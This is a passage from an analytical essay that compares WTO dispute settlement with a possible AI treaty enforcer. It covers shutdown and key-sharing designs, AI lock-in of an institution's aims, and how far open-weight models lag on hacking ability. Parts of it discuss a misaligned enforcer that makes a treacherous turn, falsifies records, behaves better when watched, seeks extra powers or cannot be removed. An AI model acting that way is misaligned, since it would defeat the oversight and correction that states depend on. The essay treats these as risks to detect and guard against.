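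The same rule applies to setting up a panel, except that a single member can block the first request. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on new Section 301 tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent. Brazil can repeat the request on 17 December, and the United States cannot block it again on its own (Veja, *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC*, 2026).

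Automatic adoption made a panel's mistakes more dangerous, so members added a right of appeal to an Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom would hear each appeal. But they kept the old consensus rule for appointing those seven, so a single government could still block an appointment even though it could no longer block a ruling.

### One dispute from complaint to payment

A dispute over cotton between Brazil and the United States went through every stage of WTO dispute settlement. Brazil argued that American subsidies encouraged farmers to grow too much cotton, which lowered the world price and hurt Brazilian growers. It requested consultations in September 2002. The two sides normally have 60 days to settle before the complainant can ask for a panel. Reich (2017) found in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* that about a fifth of disputes end in agreement at this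 stage. Brazil and the United States did not reach one, and members established a panel in March 2003. The panel ruled mainly for Brazil in September 2004. The United States appealed, and the Appellate Body upheld the main findings in March 2005.

Members adopted the rulings that month, and the United States received deadlines later in the year. Congress repealed one of the subsidies in 2006, but Brazil considered this inadequate and asked for a second panel to judge whether the United States had complied. Brazil won again, and won the second appeal in June 2008.

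Only then did arbitrators decide how far Brazil could retaliate. Brazil had asked for more than $2 billion a year. In August 2009 the arbitrators allowed $147.3 million a year for the subsidies that lowered the cotton price, plus an amount for export credit guarantees that would vary from year to year. Brazil calculated the total for 2010 at $829 million. It prepared to take $591 million of this through higher tariffs on American goods and threatened to take the rest by suspending protection for American patents and copyrights. Shortly before the tariffs were due to start, the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while the two sides looked for a settlement. In 2014 the United States paid a final $300 million and Brazil dropped the case.

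The WTO's judges decided whether the United States had broken the rules and its arbitrators capped the penalty, but it was up to Brazil to impose it. The WTO thus separates adjudication from enforcement, much as the IAEA's Board refers violators to the Security Council.

Retaliation by the injured party works badly for countries with small markets. Higher tariffs raise prices for the retaliating country's own consumers, and a small market's tariffs do little harm to a large exporter. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) gives this as one reason why large traders bring more cases. Delay also favours the violator, because WTO penalties do not normally cover past losses. In one case, Brazil waited seven years for permission to retaliate.

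A machine enforcer could punish violators much sooner, and on behalf of weak and strong states alike. It would also remove a source of restraint. Brazil could choose to accept $147.3 million a year instead of a trade war, but a machine that punished automatically could not settle unless its designers allowed for it.

### How often governments comply

By the end of 2024, members had requested consultations 631 times and established 376 panels, according to WITA (2026), an American association of trade specialists. The panels had issued 297 reports, and parties had appealed 195 of them. By comparison, the International Court of Justice opened 201 cases between 1947 and September 2025.

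Governments used the system most at the beginning. Reich counts about 38 cases a year from 1995 to 1999 and about 19 a year from 2007 to 2016. In the first period, many governments were probably bringing complaints they had saved up for the new rules. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports that members started 10 disputes in 2024 and 13 in 2025.

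WTO officials have often put compliance with rulings at around 90 per cent, but the figure depends on the counting method. Reich treats a loser as compliant unless the winner starts a compliance case or asks permission to retaliate. Suppose governments lose 100 cases. In 80 they comply fully, in ten they comply only partly but the winner decides that another case would cost too much, and in the last ten the winner starts a compliance case. Reich's method would give a compliance rate of 90 per cent, although governments complied fully in only 80 cases. The method can also understate compliance, if a winner starts a compliance case against a government that has done what the ruling required.

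Yildirim (2019), in *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)*, instead tracked more than 150 laws and other measures that governments adopted in response to adverse rulings. These measures are direct evidence that a government acted, though a new law may leave part of the violation in place. Settlements also make compliance harder to count. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* covers 34 matters in which other members complained about China. Of the 27 that had ended, China implemented rulings in 12 and reached an agreed solution in 15. An agreed solution satisfies the complainant but does not show that China removed the measure.

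### The American case and the replies

Under President Obama, the United States began using its veto over appointments, and in 2016 it blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member of the Appellate Body because of his rulings. President Trump's first administration blocked all appointments from 2017, and President Biden's continued the block. Members serve four-year terms, so the body shrank as terms ended. An appeal needs three members, and on 11 December 2019 only one remained. That member's term ended in November 2020.

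The United States argues that judges may apply the text governments agreed to but not add to it. The Dispute Settlement Understanding itself says that rulings cannot add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. In October 2026 the United States listed 56 occasions between 2000 and 2019 on which, in its view, the Appellate Body had broken this rule, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

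The best-known example concerns dumping, which means selling goods abroad for less than at home. An importing country may charge an extra tariff on dumped goods. Suppose a company charges $100 at home and sells one item in the United States for $90 and another for $110. On average it has not dumped. American officials used a method called zeroing, which would count the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, not minus $10. They would therefore find $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, or 5 per cent.

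The WTO's agreement on dumping does not mention zeroing by name, and it requires panels to accept a national authority's reading if the text permits more than one. The Appellate Body nevertheless ruled against zeroing repeatedly. In 2008 it overturned a panel that had disagreed and wrote that panels should follow its earlier rulings unless they had cogent reasons not to, although nothing in the text gave its rulings that force. Americans also complained that appeals ran past their 90-day limit and that judges finished cases after their terms had ended.

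A national parliament can rewrite a law if it dislikes a court's interpretation. WTO members have rarely managed anything similar, because amendments normally need a consensus that includes the countries that won the cases. Reich recounts that members began reviewing the dispute rules in 1997, missed deadlines in 1999 and 2003, and were still discussing the rules in 2017. The United States therefore had a reasonable complaint that judges could create a rule that nobody could remove.

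Other governments can reply that the Appellate Body treated the United States like everyone else. Kucik, in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, found that the United States lost 89 per cent of the cases against it, compared with an average of 92 per cent for all members. This is good evidence against a bias towards any one country, but it does not rebut the charge of overreach, because every defendant would lose often if the court stretched the rules in favour of complainants. Loss rates would also be high if governments sued only when they expected to win.

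Both sides can use Kucik's figures on precedent. The Appellate Body followed its earlier rulings 77 per cent of the time and extended them 10 per cent of the time. Exporters benefit from consistent rulings, and a court that usually follows its earlier rulings is not inventing law in every case. But one extension can matter a lot if later panels have to follow it. *Legalization and Compliance* offers the critics some further support. It finds that the content of rulings affects whether governments comply, apart from the political and economic stakes, and it links judicial activity to declining support for the system.

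The United States also gained from the court. It had filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). And it had a lawful alternative to the block, because three quarters of the members can adopt a binding interpretation that overrides the judges' reading. But this would take 125 of the 166 votes, and many members benefited from the rulings that the United States disliked.

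The most persuasive objection is to the remedy, the American block on appointments. Colombia, speaking for 132 members, maintains that members have a legal duty to fill vacancies as they arise and that talks about reform are no reason to stop hearing appeals. The United States replies that it cannot accept a court that continues unchanged while members discuss its faults. Even if all 56 American examples of overreach are sound, the block has also removed the means of enforcing rulings that nobody considers overreach.

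Comerma notes that scholars disagree about whether the system failed because of judicial overreach, because the WTO's members could not govern it, or because the political bargain behind it had worn away. American conduct in 2026 supports the last explanation more than the United States admits. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February the United States appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, although the Appellate Body could not hear the case. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group often critical of American trade policy, the United States also doubts that even a reformed system would be viable. It would have less reason to doubt this if overreach were its only concern.

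### Appeals into the void and the substitute court

An appeal suspends a panel's ruling until the Appellate Body decides the appeal. The Appellate Body has no judges, so a losing member can appeal and continue the disputed policy without facing authorised retaliation. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division told Mail & Guardian in September 2026 that there had been 25 such appeals, including four in the past year. WITA had published a higher count, 31, eight months earlier.

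The possibility of such an appeal also weakens the complainant's position in disputes that settle earlier. Suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of winning a case worth $100 million, and litigation costs $10 million. If losers always comply, bringing the case is worth $80 million on average. If two losers in three appeal into the void, it is worth only $20 million, and the complainant will accept a much worse settlement.

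Members still use the system. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, says it is a myth that dispute settlement has stopped functioning, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. Retaliation remains possible where nobody has appealed to the paralysed Appellate Body. The WTO reported that in late 2025 members authorised the European Union to retaliate against American duties on Spanish olives.

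In 2020 a group of members created a substitute court, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The dispute rules had always let two governments settle a case by arbitration, and MPIA members promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with one another. Three arbitrators from a standing pool hear the appeal, and their award binds both sides. By March 2026 the arrangement covered 61 WTO members, counting the European Union and each of its 27 member states separately. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists them.

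| Region | MPIA participants in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Europe | European Union and its member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, Hong Kong, Japan, Macao, Malaysia, New Zealand, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, Viet Nam |
| Americas | Barbados, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay |
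| Africa | Benin |

By then, MPIA arbitrators had decided only two appeals in six years. The first, in 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and Colombia changed its procedures in response. The second, in 2025, concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from pursuing cases abroad. Okonjo-Iweala argues in the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* that the MPIA's real achievement is the promise not to appeal into the void. That promise may lead governments to settle or to accept a panel's ruling.

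The MPIA cannot bind a government that has not joined it. Comerma counts 327 complaints against the European Union, the United States, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025. More than half were against the two that have not joined, the United States (165) and Russia (11). India and Indonesia have not joined either. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member.

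### The position in late 2026

In 2022 members set a 2024 deadline for restoring a working system, and they missed it. Their positions had reportedly moved closer only on help for developing countries that want to use the system, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that they closed the conference without an overall declaration or agreement on their main priorities. On dispute settlement, the chair's summary referred only to continuing the work "when conditions are ripe".

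Talks resumed in Geneva under a new chair. *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (Trade β Blog, 2026) reports that members agreed in September that they first needed to relearn the history of the system and of their own earlier negotiations. They have since held sessions on alternatives to litigation, access for poorer countries, and making panel reports final. Final panel reports would abolish appeals, so a losing party could no longer block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. On 24 November the United States blocked, for the 102nd time, the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

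### What an AI judge would still need from states

An AI judge would need no appointments, and states could copy it instead of searching for a successor, but it would still depend on things that states control.

| What the AI needs | How a state could withhold it | Nearest parallel in the WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Shut out sensors and inspectors | Refusing to give a panel documents |
| Electricity and chips | Cut off the building where the AI runs | Withholding contributions to the budget |
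| Updates | Refuse to approve a new version | Blocking an appointment |
| Acceptance | Ignore a ruling, or obstruct the appeal | Appealing into the void |

A state might stop an AI enforcer faster than the United States stopped the Appellate Body. From 2017, the United States had to wait more than two years for enough members' terms to expire. If the AI ran on the expiring chips that Petrie and colleagues suggest, a single refused update could stop it within three months.

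The harm done by blocking appointments depends on what the treaty prescribes when nobody can hear an appeal. Under WTO rules, a panel ruling that is appealed cannot take effect until the appeal is decided. If the rules had instead let a ruling stand whenever nobody heard the appeal within 90 days, the American block would have ended appeals but left the panels' rulings in force. Suppose panels get ten rulings in every 100 wrong. Under the present rule, losers can escape all 100 by appealing, including the 90 correct ones, while under the alternative the ten wrong ones would stand. The alternative is better unless a wrong ruling that stands does more than nine times as much harm as a correct ruling that lapses. An AI's order to admit inspectors would probably pass this test, so it could take effect even if a state had obstructed the appeal. An order to destroy chips might not, because a mistake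 could start a war.

Another response is to remove the veto over appointments. The 132 governments that want to fill the vacancies make up about 80 per cent of the WTO's members, so a majority vote would have kept the Appellate Body running. But the United States could then have responded to what it considered overreach only by ignoring the rulings or leaving the WTO. The members had already removed the veto over individual rulings in 1995. Blocking appointments was therefore one of the few ways a single government could still act on its objections, which is partly why an objection to particular rulings turned into an attack on the whole court.

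Overreach could develop much faster with an AI. The 56 American examples accumulated over two decades, but an AI that ruled that three linked training runs count as one could apply that reading to a thousand data centres the same day. If the treaty offered no way to reject the reading, the states that lost would have a reason to withhold data or updates from the AI, which would block its sound rulings too.

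The parties could instead keep a narrow veto. Any new interpretation might apply only to the case at hand and lapse after a year unless the parties adopted it. A state could abuse this by rejecting every interpretation that went against it, so it should have to give something up each time it rejects one. The cotton settlement worked a little like this, because the United States paid $147.3 million a year while it kept subsidies that the judges had ruled against. Payment suits trade disputes, where money can make up for much of the harm, far better than it suits a forbidden training run, because no payment would undo the spread of a dangerous model.

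Reversing the consensus rule, as the WTO did, would not help in a treaty between two rivals, because the winner could always save a ruling and the loser would have no protection against a biased judge. Letting the loser block rulings would bring back the GATT veto. The parties would need a third group, perhaps judges from states outside the dispute, to decide whether the AI had exceeded its powers, and would have to stop either rival from blocking their appointment. They would also need this arrangement before the AI gained the power to carry out its own rulings, because a state could then no longer refuse to comply and accept retaliation, as a government that loses at the WTO can.

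## Handing over the power to compel

Governments can defy the WTO, and how far they could defy an AI enforcer depends on what it can do without anyone's consent.

### Degrees of coercive authority

The table divides the measures that Scher considers, from sanctions to destroying infrastructure, into four powers that states could give an AI separately.

| Power | What the AI does after finding a breach | How people could reverse a mistake |
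|---|---|---|
| Recommending sanctions | Advises governments, which decide for themselves | Ignore the advice |
| Triggering agreed penalties | Starts a penalty fixed in the treaty, such as taking money from a deposit | Repay the money |
| Disabling chips | Withholds their licences or destroys them | Issue new licences, or replace the chips over months or years |
| Controlling weapons | Destroys equipment or buildings | Pay compensation, unless a war has already started |

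States need to be able to undo the AI's mistakes and take back its authority. They can easily do both with the first two powers. It is less clear that they could do so with power over chips. Suppose the AI issues the licences for every advanced chip in a country, and the army, the power companies and the government's own AI systems all run on those chips. A government that tried to remove the enforcer could lose all of these at once, even though the enforcer controls no weapons. States could reduce this danger by allowing the enforcer to disable only chips at declared training sites.

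The handover is least likely to be reversible once the AI controls weapons. In Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the AI would warn a state preparing an invasion that it could not succeed. If the state went ahead, the AI would destroy the state's weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that was not aligned with it, so nobody would have a system strong enough to remove it. Neyman suggests that if states refuse to give the AI the forces it needs, it could try to keep the peace through diplomacy alone.

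States could also keep the power to disable chips for themselves. Under Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo describes in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each rival would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the two would build in third countries, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the buildings without bloodshed. He proposes this because computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much. Removing an enforcer after ten years would likewise return states to a more dangerous rivalry than the one they had left.

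### The shutdown dilemma

Suppose a state would gain 20 units from a forbidden training run and lose 100 if the enforcer punished it. The enforcer catches 90 per cent of such runs, so the expected penalty is 90 and the state keeps to the treaty. If the state has a chance s of switching the enforcer off before the penalty takes effect, the expected penalty falls to 90(1 − s), and the state gains by cheating once s exceeds 78 per cent. An enforcer that one party can reliably switch off does not deter that party, and the other parties then have little reason to keep their own promises.

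Taking away the switch restores deterrence, but it also prevents anyone from correcting the enforcer. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses an extreme case, the control systems that the Soviet Union is thought to have built so that sensor readings alone could trigger nuclear retaliation. Such a device is credible because nobody can persuade it not to retaliate, but this also makes it dangerous in conditions its designers did not foresee. During the Cold War, unusual weather contributed to mistaken near-launches. According to the essay, the Soviet government apparently told outsiders little about the system, which wasted much of its value as a deterrent.

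The dilemma is less severe if states distinguish between cancelling a penalty, pausing the enforcer and replacing it. Replacement can be slow without weakening deterrence much, since a state accused today will still face its penalty if replacing the AI takes a year. But a malfunctioning enforcer could do great harm in that year, so the parties also need a way to pause it quickly that the accused state cannot use alone.

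### Shared keys, votes, expiry and divided powers

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that AI chips could accept a change to their rules only when k out of n parties had signed it, so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions. States could use the same method to pause an enforcer. With only two parties, this method has the same weakness as a key divided between them, because one rival can always either stop the enforcer or keep a biased one running, depending on whether a pause needs one signature or two.

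Adding neutral states makes it harder for either bloc to control the decision to pause the enforcer. Suppose two rivals each have two dependable allies, and three neutral states bring the number of keyholders to nine. If a pause takes three keys, either bloc can stop an honest enforcer, and if it takes seven, either bloc can protect a biased one. If it takes five, a bloc needs two of the three neutrals to do either. If each neutral has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to a bloc's pressure, independently of the others, the bloc has a 2.8 per cent chance of getting at least two. With nine neutrals and a threshold of eight keys out of 15, it needs five neutrals, and its chance falls below one in a thousand. In practice a great power could threaten all nine with the same sanctions, so the real chance would be higher.

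Amending the enforcer's duties should take a larger majority than pausing it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that an update could change how chips accept later updates, so a temporary majority could lower the threshold and then govern alone. A high threshold prevents this but also protects bad rules. If amendments required 12 of 15 keys, a bloc holding three would need only one neutral keyholder to block any repair. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that war is the last resort today, and that if the enforcer bans it, bargaining over how to retire the enforcer will depend heavily on what each state gets when talks fail. A state that does well under the existing rules might never agree to change them.

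Expiry dates give such a state a reason to negotiate, though an accused state could abuse them by blocking renewal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes a fallback set of baseline rules among its options. If a treaty had one, an enforcer whose authority lapsed could go back to monitoring and short pauses instead of shutting down. The accused state would then gain less from blocking renewal.

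The parties could also divide power inside the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that pass everything through two security processors, one built by each bloc, and lock down if the processors' outputs differ. They warn against letting one bloc build the only security processor, because that bloc could plant flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips. For an enforcer, using two processors has the same drawback as requiring two rival AI systems to agree, because an accused state's processor could block a justified penalty.

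All of these arrangements offer some protection against a dishonest state or an accidental malfunction, but much less against a misaligned enforcer that can overpower the people who hold the keys. An expiry date works only if the AI depends on something others control, such as a licence or a fuel supply, and an armed AI may be able to seize either. States could leave the weapons with human crews from several countries, who would act on the AI's orders. The crews could refuse an unjust order, but their governments could also tell them to block legitimate enforcement.

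### How an AI could keep an institution's aims fixed

If these safeguards failed, states might have to live with the enforcer's original aims for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how AI could preserve an institution's aims for longer than any human government has lasted.

Judges interpreting a written constitution have to guess what its founders would have thought about new cases. The founders of an AI institution could discuss many difficult cases with an AI and then store the AI itself. Errors in the stored data are also easy to correct by comparing digital copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point in the data, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure is about 0.001 per cent. Keeping copies on several continents would protect the data from any local disaster.

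A working AI has to keep learning, however, and learning might change its aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest returning to the stored original whenever an important new question comes up. The institution would start several fresh copies, brief each one differently and let them compare their conclusions. It would often reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. Where a job required long experience, less experienced systems would supervise the system doing it. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, a cautious institution could keep its systems from encountering it, or even halt progress in philosophy.

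The institution must also be able to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider one that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems could replace human soldiers and officials, whose defections have brought down past governments. The AI systems would not age or need successors, and there could be enough of them to watch everyone who might threaten the institution.

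These methods would work well against random errors, but they would do nothing about a mistake in the original, because every fresh copy would share it and the majority vote would confirm it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such an institution is feasible. They do not predict that anyone will build one, or that it will be possible as soon as AI reaches human level. They are more confident about storing the institution's aims and defending it than about keeping its AI systems loyal, since they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution that gave up growth and new technology could avoid most causes of change. They do not claim that permanence is good. They think it could be a catastrophe if the aims were bad, and that it might be better to allow change only from a few approved sources,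 such as democratic votes.

They also point out that an institution could become stable gradually, securing itself first for a few decades and then for centuries, with no clear moment when its aims became permanent. States that routinely renewed an enforcer's authority might therefore not discover that they could no longer remove it until they tried.

### How an early handover could fail

The hardest failure to foresee would be a treacherous turn by an enforcer with the wrong aims. Warning signs include falsified records, better behaviour when the AI seems to expect to be observed, and repeated requests for powers its duties do not require. Any of these should halt the handover, but their absence would be little evidence that the AI has the right aims.

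One government, or a few people within it, might also capture an enforcer whose original aims were sound. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, as Katzke and Futerman do, that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. A jointly owned enforcer would be harder to seize, but the group that approves its updates could shrink over time. The parties should worry if one state's officials start to replace neutral staff, or if emergency exceptions keep favouring the same state. They can also compare how well the enforcer detects planted violations in different countries. Suppose it finds 80 of the 100 planted in one state and 95 of the 100 in its rival. If it were equally good at detecting violations in both, chance would produce so wide a gap in only about one in a thousand such tests.

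An enforcer can do harm even when it follows its instructions. If the parties failed to lower an outdated cap on computing, for example, the enforcer would let dangerous models through while punishing a hospital whose harmless medical model went slightly over the limit. Its record would look perfect because every ruling followed the treaty. Reviewers could detect the problem by recording separately whether each ruling was correct under the treaty and whether it was sensible. If the two judgements differed more and more often, the parties would need to change the treaty before giving the AI the power to punish.

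A false finding could also start a war. Suppose the enforcer wrongly disables a lawful data centre. The government believes an attack has begun and disperses its missiles. The enforcer treats the dispersal as another breach and punishes that too. If each punishment has a probability r of provoking a reaction that the enforcer also punishes, one false finding leads on average to 1/(1 − r) punishments. That is about 1.4 if r is 30 per cent and five if r is 80 per cent.

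When few states cheat, many alarms will be false, so the parties should estimate r in exercises before any handover. It would be a warning sign if governments put their forces on alert after a simulated shutdown, or if the enforcer acted faster than officials could telephone one another. The parties could require people to review the original finding before the enforcer punishes any reaction to its own actions. The review would have to be quick, because a real violator would take advantage of the delay.

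Finally, people may lose the ability to take over from the AI. Governments that rely on the enforcer will be tempted to cut their inspectorates and intelligence services, and the people who remain will get less practice. The parties could measure this by disconnecting the AI for a week each year and counting how many planted violations human inspectors find. If the inspectors found 70 of 100 in the first year and 40 in the fifth, states would be losing their fallback even if the AI was working perfectly. Shrinking budgets for human inspectors and rulings that no outside expert can explain would be earlier signs.

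### The timing rule

Most of these dangers are reasons to wait, but a catastrophe that an enforcer might have prevented could happen in the meantime. Let q be the chance that a handover fails if states go ahead now, q′ the chance that it fails if they wait a year, and h the yearly chance of a catastrophe without an enforcer. Handing over now turns out well with probability 1 − q. Waiting turns out well only if the world gets through the year and the later handover succeeds, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − q′). States should therefore wait another year if:

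q − q′ > h(1 − q′)

Suppose h is 2 per cent. If a year's work would cut the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent, states should wait, because the fall of 5 percentage points is larger than 1.7 (2 per cent of 85). If it would cut the chance only from 5 to 4 per cent, they should act, because the fall of 1 point is smaller than 1.92 (2 per cent of 96).

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived a continuous version of this rule for deploying superintelligence, under which waiting is better as long as the proportional growth rate of the chance of success exceeds the background risk. The table applies the yearly rule to a handover that would have a 20 per cent chance of failing today, with h constant at 2 per cent.

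| Yearly cut in the chance of failure, as a share of the previous year's | How long to wait | Chance of failure at handover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Not at all | 20% |
| 10% | Two years | 16% |
| 30% | Four years | 5% |
| 50% | Three years | 2.5% |
| 90% | One year | 2% |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little. Bostrom (2026) found the same pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of ageing or disease without radical medical advances. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence immediately gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance of annihilation exceeds about 97 per cent. That figure does not apply to an enforcer with narrow duties, because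 such an enforcer would not cure ageing.

The yearly rule assumes that a successful handover removes the danger completely. In the example where the chance of a failed handover falls from 5 to 4 per cent, the choice would be almost even if the enforcer still left a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe. Acting now would give a 94.05 per cent chance of getting safely through the year and the handover, and waiting would give a 94.08 per cent chance.

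Looking only one year ahead can also mislead. Suppose researchers expect the chance of failure to fall from 5 to 4 per cent in the first year and to 0.5 per cent in the second. Waiting one year is worse than acting now, but waiting two years raises the chance of a good outcome from 95 to about 95.6 per cent.

The most questionable assumption is that a failed handover is exactly as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Civilisation might recover from a war or a pandemic, but perhaps not from a hostile enforcer that nobody could remove. If a failed handover is k times as bad, states should wait when:

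q − q′ > h(1/k − q′)

If a failed handover is twice as bad as the catastrophe (k = 2), the right-hand side in the second example falls from 1.92 to 0.92 percentage points, and states should wait for the improvement from 5 to 4 per cent instead of acting immediately. If k is more than 20, even certain catastrophe would be better than a 5 per cent chance of a failed handover. But if people could undo most of the damage, so that a failed handover was only a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, states should act immediately even when waiting would cut the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent. This supports granting reversible powers early and withholding control of weapons for much longer.

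Governments may apply the rule with their own survival in mind. Binder notes that a government facing nuclear war would accept a larger gamble than is best for humanity. If it put its own yearly risk at 10 per cent, it would hand over power at once, even if the handover had a 20 per cent chance of failure, although the world as a whole should wait. Binder adds that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase total risk by making the gamble just safe enough for a frightened government to take.

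Waiting helps only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models pauses in AI development, using the AI Futures Project's judgements in place of measurements. In its scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A month's pause at the start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety research, lowers this to about 72 per cent. From about 16 months into the scenario, a pause does more harm than good, because the AI already in use is dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. If the research produces nothing, a pause at any point increases the danger. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so for now states would have to guess how far q falls in a year.

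## Comparing the pace of trust-building with the spread of dangerous capabilities

The timing rule for a handover treated the yearly chance of catastrophe without an enforcer as constant. That chance will probably rise if dangerous capabilities reach people who aren't bound by any agreement. States therefore have to compare how long they need to build trusted verification with how long it will take those capabilities to spread.

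Until states agree on limits, open-weight models determine how fast dangerous capabilities spread, because anyone can download them. If an agreement covered every large training run, open-weight developers would have to stop at the limit too. The danger would then come from small or hidden projects, and would depend on how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls and how many chips inspectors had failed to find.

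### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points.

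The scores behind these averages are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which closed models had passed five months earlier. Its margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which corresponds to a lag of between about eight months and zero. The margins for other models are lopsided in the same way, so the scores probably share much of the error, and an average lag over several models is more reliable than the lag of any one.

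*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures each open model's lag from the day a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier.

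Both methods count from a closed model's public release, although its developer may have had the model for months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of how Chinese companies keep up, calls it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models internally than their Chinese competitors. If a company tests a model privately for three months, and an open model matches it four months after release, anyone the company gives access at the start of testing has seven months to prepare.

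Cyberattacks are the best-measured dangerous capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The institute also had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had found that open models lagged by six to ten months.

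AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Tests differ on whether the next model, GLM-5.3, is behind the closed frontier at all. In Z.ai's own tests, it beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier was six to seven months earlier. Barry's figure is probably the better guide, because a combined score is harder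 for a developer to optimise for than a single benchmark.

### How fast hacking ability grows

If open models stay a constant time behind the leading models, that lag becomes more dangerous when the leading models improve quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure how long a person would need to do the hacking jobs that AI can complete. By early 2026, the figure was about three hours. It had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. Open models trailed by 5.7 months, or one doubling, so they could handle jobs about half as long.

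If that trend held, closed models would be able to do tasks that take an expert a month, or about 168 hours, near the end of 2028, and open models would follow in the spring of 2029. But the starting point depends on how much computing the tester allows. GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Starting from 10.5 hours, open models would reach month-long tasks by mid-2028.

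Both dates extrapolate far beyond the tasks that Lyptus tested, and progress does not always follow the trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend. Another jump like that would make both dates earlier.

### Falling computing requirements

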